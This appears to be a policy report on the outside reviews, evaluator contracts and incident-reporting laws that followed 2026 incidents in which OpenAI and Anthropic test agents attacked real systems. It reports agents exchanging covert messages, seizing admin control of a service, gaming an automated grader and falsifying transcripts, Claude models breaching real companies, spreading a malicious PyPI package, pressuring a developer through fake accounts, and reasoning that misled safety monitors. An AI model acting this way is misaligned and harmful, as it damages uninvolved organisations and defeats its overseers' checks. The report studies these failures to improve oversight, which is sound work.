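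METR says it accepts no money from the companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. It is funded by donations, and announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. Its policy rules out the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't cover friendships, or donations from foundations that may own shares in an AI company.

Sacks's criticism is less relevant to the Hugging Face review than it may seem. Sympathy for Anthropic would give METR a reason to be hard on OpenAI, but its need for access to OpenAI's models would give it a reason to be lenient. These pressures may partly offset each other, but readers can't tell by how much. A list of each reviewer's past employers, shareholdings and close personal ties to AI companies would help them judge.

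A commissioner who accepted only members with nothing to gain or lose from the findings would probably have made METR a technical adviser rather than a member. She would then have needed someone else who could understand 70,000 messages full of the agents' private jargon, and few such people may have been available at the end of July.

### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as METR's. OpenAI's report is less than half as long but covers a much longer period, from April to late July. It also contains the most important facts about how OpenAI's staff responded, which the terms of METR's review had excluded.

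Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity brought that service down, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents that would attack Hugging Face began posting messages the next day.

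OpenAI acknowledges that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that its incident response leaders did not appreciate the significance of the message board in early July. It doesn't explain what the staff on call knew on 27 June, who accepted their advice, or whether anyone wanted to wait longer before restarting the tests. The alert fell within the dates that OpenAI set for METR, but none of METR's seven questions covered it.

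OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training or testing. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have overseen the investigation and the planned repairs. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent. The committee is more distant from the test than the staff who ran it, but it is still part of the organisation whose decisions are in question.

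OpenAI also used CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, to validate "key findings" and suggest improvements. OpenAI doesn't identify those findings, so readers can't tell whether CrowdStrike checked the decision of 27 June or only the technical sequence of the attack. CrowdStrike was one of the experts OpenAI retained to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement similar to Capital One's with Mandiant. It gives the public much less information than METR's 91 pages.

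METR's report was most useful where it differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out, days earlier, how to generate the answers, and were mostly trying to learn how the automated marker worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate. Sol classified about 60 per cent of a group of 100 attackers as focused mainly on the marker, and about 30 per cent as focused mainly on solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, but it also quotes messages and reasoning that support its explanation.

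Better protection for the answers might be enough if the agents were only trying to get them. If the agents were trying to deceive whoever checks their work, OpenAI also has to worry about whether those checks are reliable.

The two reports also seem to conflict on the falsified transcripts. OpenAI says no attempt it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. OpenAI may have meant only that agents didn't rewrite earlier entries, and METR found no successful case of that either. The reviewers couldn't resolve the matter before publication because they hadn't seen OpenAI's report, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

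The same restriction applies to OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI is assessing its own safeguards.

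### The criticism and the score

The sharpest published criticism of the review's scope came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that did the review. He told the New York Times that the review had covered "only a small part" of what happened. He thought the later break-in at OpenAI itself was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. His criticism carries particular weight because he had reason to promote his own organisation's work.

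Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the secrecy. She pointed out that outside specialists get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee and a frequent critic of OpenAI, complained that no law had required any oversight. Representative Suhas Subramanyam said even reporting such incidents was still voluntary and called for making it mandatory.

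OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the experience to improve future investigations. METR also called the review an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts at a busy time. These replies answer the charge that OpenAI hid the agents' behaviour, but not Shlegeris's complaint about subjects that the reviewers never had permission to examine.

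| Question | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | OpenAI chose METR and Redwood | Weak |
| Who pays them? | METR's donors, though OpenAI gave about $400,000 in computing credits and controls future access | Fairly strong |
| Who sets the questions? | METR and OpenAI agreed them, but OpenAI set the dates and added a question, and the terms excluded its own response | Weak |
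| Who controls the evidence? | OpenAI, which eventually handed over nearly all the relevant transcripts and let METR test whether they were complete | Mixed |
| Who can change or stop the report? | OpenAI could remove anything non-public, and METR also made changes in response to its comments | Weak |
| What part did the reviewers have in the failure? | None known for the three people, but they relied on a model that took part | Mixed |

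The review was better than these scores suggest, because OpenAI didn't fully use its powers. Unlike the Post Office with Second Sight, it gave the reviewers more access than it had promised, within the limits it had set. But another company could sign the same terms, end the review after two days and still call it independent.

OpenAI could have removed the review's most serious weakness by adding one question about why its staff let the tests continue after 27 June. METR's researchers specialise in AI behaviour and may not have been the right people to answer it. An experienced accident investigator with access to the on-call staff and their messages from that day could probably have answered it without reading any transcripts.

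## Other AI incident reviews of 2026 and the terms given to evaluators

OpenAI brought in outsiders after the Hugging Face break-in but excluded its own response from their review. Anthropic began with an internal investigation. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it started searching the records of its cyber tests for agents that had reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three cases in which its model, Claude, had broken into real organisations. It published an account on 30 July.

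### Anthropic and Irregular review their own tests

Irregular, a contractor that builds cyber tests for AI companies, had supplied the exercises. In each one, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were in fact online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) puts this down to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Three models reached real systems:

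- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
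- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic did the review with Irregular, which was also conducting its own investigation. Working together made sense in the first week because Irregular knew how it had set up the tests and the victims needed a warning. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. But working together also meant that the first account of the failure came from the two companies that had caused it.

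That account is quite frank about operations, and acknowledges that both companies could have checked the internet connections beforehand and read the logs more thoroughly. Anthropic also says that, in keeping with a blameless approach, it is treating the fixes as if they were its responsibility alone. After-action reviews are supposed to work this way, and the approach probably helped the two companies cooperate. But the account doesn't tell Irregular's other clients which company left the connection open, or whose job it was to check.

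Those clients have reason to ask, since Meta and Google have also had incidents in tests that Irregular ran. If each company reviews only its own runs, it may treat a mistake that Irregular repeated for several customers as a one-off. Irregular could see the pattern, but it would be reviewing its own work.

### The fourth incident

Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). That was the more comfortable explanation, because a company can fix a network setting quickly. Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment published on 9 September.

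A fourth incident came to light in August, when Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts for METR to examine and found a set that the July search had missed. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for that search because it wanted to disclose quickly. The missed transcripts included an attack in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The outside review therefore improved the evidence before METR published anything, because Anthropic had to assemble the records for someone else.

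SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that Irregular had built all four tests. In the January test, Claude accidentally disabled its target by assigning it another machine's network address, which made the task impossible. Claude tried to quit eight times but couldn't. It then looked for another way to finish and broke into a stranger's computer. A reviewer has to decide how much of this to blame on the model and how much on an exercise it couldn't leave. Neither the company that trained the model nor the one that built the exercise is well placed to decide.

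In July, Anthropic said that Claude believed it was in a simulation, mainly because Claude had written this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such a strong claim on that basis. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence to see whether the model would act differently. According to SC Media, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 10 per cent of reruns with the transcript unaltered, and in only 17 per cent with stronger signs that the internet was real. But it abandoned the PyPI attack every time the researchers told it outright that its actions affected the real internet.

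The researchers also showed the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 one piece at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems, compared with 1 per cent in the reruns, where the model had the whole task. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and that they were reckless about the harm they might do.

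The reruns also weakened July's most hopeful finding, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran that model from an earlier point in its transcript, the model usually kept attacking.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a harsher assessment of its own product when nobody had forced it to. The July report may have been too lenient simply because Anthropic wrote it in a week. Still, anyone who read only that report would have got the wrong explanation, and many companies never publish a second report.

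After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read those and found the same four incidents but nothing else of similar severity. This is reassuring, but Claude may have been as easy to mislead as a monitor that Anthropic also tested. That monitor reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. METR had similar trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol.

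### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR for an investigation of the four incidents is much more generous than the one OpenAI offered in July. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic also said in July that it was discussing letting METR run the relevant models. The reviewers at OpenAI couldn't run the main model in the attack.

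The eight-week period that began with the announcement ended on 4 November. On 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents. This doesn't prove that none had appeared, because the list also omits METR's August report on Hugging Face. METR may also have used its option to take longer.

In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff tried to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The four incidents began in January and went unnoticed until July. The exercise may have been unrelated to the monitoring of contractors' tests, but METR should clarify this in its report. If the exercise did cover a system that should have caught the attacks, METR would be reviewing the failure of something it had tested.

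### The UK institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, with its cyber safeguards switched off for the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

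The institute doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than Anthropic to go easy on Claude, and its report is outside evidence about how Claude behaved. But the institute chose to connect the model to the internet, so the report is a self-assessment of whether the test was safe to run. The developer who received the malicious code would want someone else to judge the test's safety.

Anthropic planned its own assessment of the institute's transcripts, so each side could examine the other's work. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they had noticed they were being tested. The first explanation would be more favorable to the company that trained them.

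Anthropic's own experiments are inconclusive. In a simulated version of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a closer replica of the PyPI attack, however, the two newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Unlike the parties to an NTSB investigation, Anthropic and the institute had no neutral investigator overseeing them.

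### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI each negotiated terms for outside reviewers after an incident. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to have embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Such evaluators would already know the systems when an incident occurred and wouldn't have to negotiate access before starting a review.

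The companies still had to write the contracts. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. On 14 October METR set out what it wanted from developers, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

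Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It is setting up three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
2. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.
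3. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's risk assessment teams. They can report on risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto what they write. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

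Customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. If Anthropic had its lawyers hire the technical experts after an incident, as Capital One did, privilege could prevent METR's staff from reading the best analysis of what happened, even if they were working on site. The agreement would be stronger if it required Anthropic to keep a non-privileged factual record of any incident.

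UA.News reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Those inspectors have similar desks and passes, but banks don't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR. More than 100 researchers have signed an open letter on the independence of evaluators, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports concern that companies could influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling access.

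### The first test of the terms

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. It was the first test of the new right to publish, though it wasn't an incident review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still give its conclusions, but readers mostly had to take them on trust.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published two weeks earlier, had much weaker formal protection. The reviewers worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

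The older terms were not necessarily better. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so they saw much less that the company might want to hide. An evaluator with access to almost everything will base its conclusions on material that the company has never shown anyone else. Better access can therefore lead to more redactions, which makes the number of redactions a poor measure of a company's openness.

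METR can at least publicly object to particular redactions, although it can't reveal what they cover. It has also been willing to criticise Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low.

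An incident review might lose less useful detail to redaction than an assessment of research speed, because the commands an agent typed, or when someone read an alert, will usually reveal less to a competitor than evidence of how quickly the company is improving its models. Anthropic could reassure readers by letting someone outside both organisations decide disputed redactions.

### An evaluator that is also a business partner

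Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Faculty would evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, and assess whether they behave as intended. Unlike METR, Accenture receives a fee from Anthropic.

Accenture's fee is a smaller part of the conflict of interest than its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture could therefore lose business with its own clients if its report made Claude look dangerous. Under the US procurement test, its objectivity would be impaired even if it did the evaluations for free.

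Faculty could still do useful work for Anthropic's engineers by finding faults before a model's release, but citing that work as independent evidence after a failure would be a problem. Faculty's staff could then advise a review, or act as witnesses if they had tested the model involved, but they shouldn't decide the findings.

Excluding every paid evaluator would create a funding problem. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay for all this work and says evaluators need a viable business model. METR can refuse fees because donors support it, but there may not be enough donors to support a dozen such organizations. One solution would be a common fund that pays evaluators without letting companies choose them, as in Gujarat.

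### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord on AI it had signed in September.

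Each assessor has its own task and terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. METR and Redwood staff had already spent three weeks attacking that monitoring and reported several weaknesses in October.

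Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

The terms for Apollo and Transluce are considerably tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

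| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Records | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, tests and safety documents |
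| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | OpenAI selects whom Apollo can speak to | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Withheld material | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as a security risk, intellectual property or technically infeasible to provide | Anything OpenAI hasn't approved |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

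Under Apollo's contract, OpenAI can't ask for cuts to a report simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo's reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

The clause on staff interviews is more worrying. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A careful reviewer would look for a second source anyway, and the rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken memory.

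Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that his manager saw an alert and decided to keep a test running, and nobody wrote the decision down. Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish what he said, even though it could be the most important sentence in a report on a failure. If the contract let Apollo publish such a statement as unconfirmed, next to OpenAI's reply, OpenAI could keep most of its protection without controlling which evidence is published.

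Goodfire's role seems closest to a contractor's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but the report also means that Goodfire is assessing a company that recently considered buying it.

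None of the four agreements is for an incident review. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, according to thezvi. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal. thezvi also points out that none of the four agreements includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The terms announced in November would therefore not have covered the decision to let the cyber tests continue after the alert of 27 June.

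Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but the terms it describes do limit the assessors' independence. OpenAI has some legitimate reasons to vet people who will handle its unreleased models. A fairer clause would let OpenAI reject someone on stated security grounds and have an outsider hear any appeal.

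thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but doesn't think the agreements meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, since an employee can usually talk to colleagues without the company choosing which ones. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still broaden the terms.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute with its own staff makes OpenAI's control over interviews look worse. CNBC reported in October that the company had dismissed three employees for what it called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. thezvi describes all three as safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face.

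Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. It said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who shows an evaluator a confidential document may be helping a safety review while breaking company policy. But whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside reviewers. An engineer with something awkward to report doesn't know how the company will interpret its policy, and can see that three people who worked with outside reviewers have lost their jobs.

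All three criticised the November agreements and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. They have an obvious grievance, but also unusually direct knowledge. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised.

Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents is a partial remedy, because it expressly permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators. OpenAI could adopt the same clause and add that it won't discipline anyone for what they tell an assessor in good faith. It should also give staff a written list of the few things they may not disclose, so that they can check it before an interview.

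## Legal duties and proposals for a public investigator of AI incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let outsiders examine their 2026 incidents. New laws on frontier AI only slightly limit a company's freedom to refuse such a review. They mostly require the company to report incidents to the government and leave it to investigate the causes itself.

A duty to report requires a company to describe an incident to an authority. A periodic audit brings in an outsider on a fixed schedule, usually to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. A power to investigate lets an authority choose an incident and demand logs, emails and interviews with the people on duty. If no authority has that power, a company can file every report and pass every audit without anyone outside it learning why its AI agents attacked someone else's servers.

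### California's short report

California's law has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

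- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. The law reserves this term for risks such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.
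- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the clause on deception could apply. METR found that, in a test meant to measure hacking, agents had tried to fool the automated marker and had falsified records. But a company's lawyer could argue that a test's marker isn't one of the company's "controls", or that the deception didn't make a catastrophe more likely. The company makes this judgement first. If it decides that an incident doesn't count, the office may never hear about it unless a member of the public reports it.

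The report can be brief, but it must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. The office must review what it receives, but SB 53 gives it no express power to ask for logs or question staff.

If a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue fails to report, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can also use general powers to investigate suspected lawbreaking. Such an accountability investigation would examine whether the company had obeyed the law, and it could end without explaining the agents' behaviour.

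The public will see very little of this because the reports are exempt from public records requests. Even the versions shared with legislators may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with anonymised, combined information. An outsider therefore can't use the law to find out whether OpenAI filed a report about Hugging Face.

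SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, which matters after the three dismissals at OpenAI. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may disclose a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so this protection would not cover a safety researcher who took a concern only to METR. Adding independent investigators to the list would be a small change, and probably more useful than a shorter deadline.

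### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and require AI developers to report incidents within 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This wording makes it harder for a company to delay its report until it finishes its own inquiry.

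New York asks for the same four pieces of information as California, as IRMI explains. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make and enforce rules as broad. The department might use that power to demand fuller reports. When the governor signed the original version of the law, Fisher Phillips reported that developers would have to register with the office and pay fees towards its costs. That is a sensible way to fund oversight, because companies pay for it without choosing who does it.

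Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in a day after discovering it. The important warning was the 27 June alert about agents exchanging messages. California's definition would probably not have covered that, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed.

Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The annual audits start in 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and must assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the Act. Law firms differ on how much the public will see. Skadden and Greenberg Traurig describe a redacted report that the company must publish and send to the state within 30 days.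 Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a published summary and a report that goes to the state on request.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. An audit might reveal that a developer routinely ignores alerts. But it could begin eleven months after an incident, and the law requires the auditor to check compliance rather than explain what happened.

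An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, but the final law does not. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the requirement would have started in 2030 to give a very young auditing industry time to grow.

### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act combines reporting with a power to demand evidence. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, property or the environment. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

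Under the code, a company has to provide much more than the short statement California requires. It has to describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

On 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

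Of these laws, the EU AI Act comes closest to providing for an independent investigation. The Commission chooses the experts, and the company can't set their dates or end their work. But these powers exist to check compliance and assess large-scale risks. The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to open an inquiry after an incident or to publish its findings. It also regulates models on the European market, so it's unclear whether it covers an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the attack.

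### Officials who ask their own questions

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord doesn't create an investigator, though it may lead companies to hire more auditors.

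The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC usually investigates in private and looks for violations of the law. Its staff could therefore learn who decided to keep OpenAI's tests running in June and have no reason to publish that finding if the decision was careless but legal.

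Legislators can ask questions in public. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response for a Senate subcommittee inquiry, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. His letter raised OpenAI's failure to act when it discovered the agents' behaviour, a subject that METR's terms had excluded. Australian politicians had a similar opportunity at a parliamentary hearing. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Australian committees can summon witnesses, but they have little power over staff and servers in California.

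A hearing is a good way to get an executive to commit to an answer, but a senator with a few minutes for questions can't check that answer against 1,300 transcripts.

### The case for a public investigator

On 30 July, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation. MeriTalk reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the letter. The groups wanted the government to work with independent auditors to find out how the breach happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate. They also wanted the government to use the findings to write rules for assessing the risks of advanced models.

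The investigation the coalition requested would have been an ad hoc inquiry commissioned by the White House. It could have started quickly, but someone would first have had to negotiate access with OpenAI because the request relied on existing law.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a permanent body in a September Guardian article. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes much of it. Arnold and Llerena noted that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and that several attorneys general had shown interest, but argued that no agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

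Arnold and Llerena model their proposed federal investigator of AI incidents on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can compel evidence. The investigator would be able to demand documents and testimony, employ people who can examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, Arnold and Llerena would allow an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and limit it to that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a company didn't face several investigations of the same events.

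METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases of AI agent misbehaviour, with permission to run the models and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident, patterns of agent misbehaviour across the industry and ways to anticipate more of it. METR would probably get work from such investigations, so it isn't neutral, but it knows from experience what OpenAI's reviewers couldn't see.

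The most detailed academic design, Ortega's *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), predates the incidents and draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. The company would have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could help contain the damage, investigate the cause with extensive access to the model, and order every relevant company to improve its safeguards.

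Ortega's definition avoids California's main weakness because it doesn't depend on how many people are hurt. If a company had claimed that its test agents couldn't communicate with one another, the alert of 27 June would have contradicted that claim. The company would have had to report it the next day, more than a week before agents began posting about Hugging Face. As written, the proposal covers only models in public use, though Ortega notes that companies could also write such cases for internal use. After the events of 2026, extending the proposal to internal use looks essential.

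An agency that can order changes to a company's safeguards would have a conflict of interest if it later had to investigate why those safeguards failed, because its own orders could have contributed to the failure. The NTSB avoids this conflict by leaving regulation to other agencies, but it then has to persuade them to act on its recommendations.

### The bills in Congress

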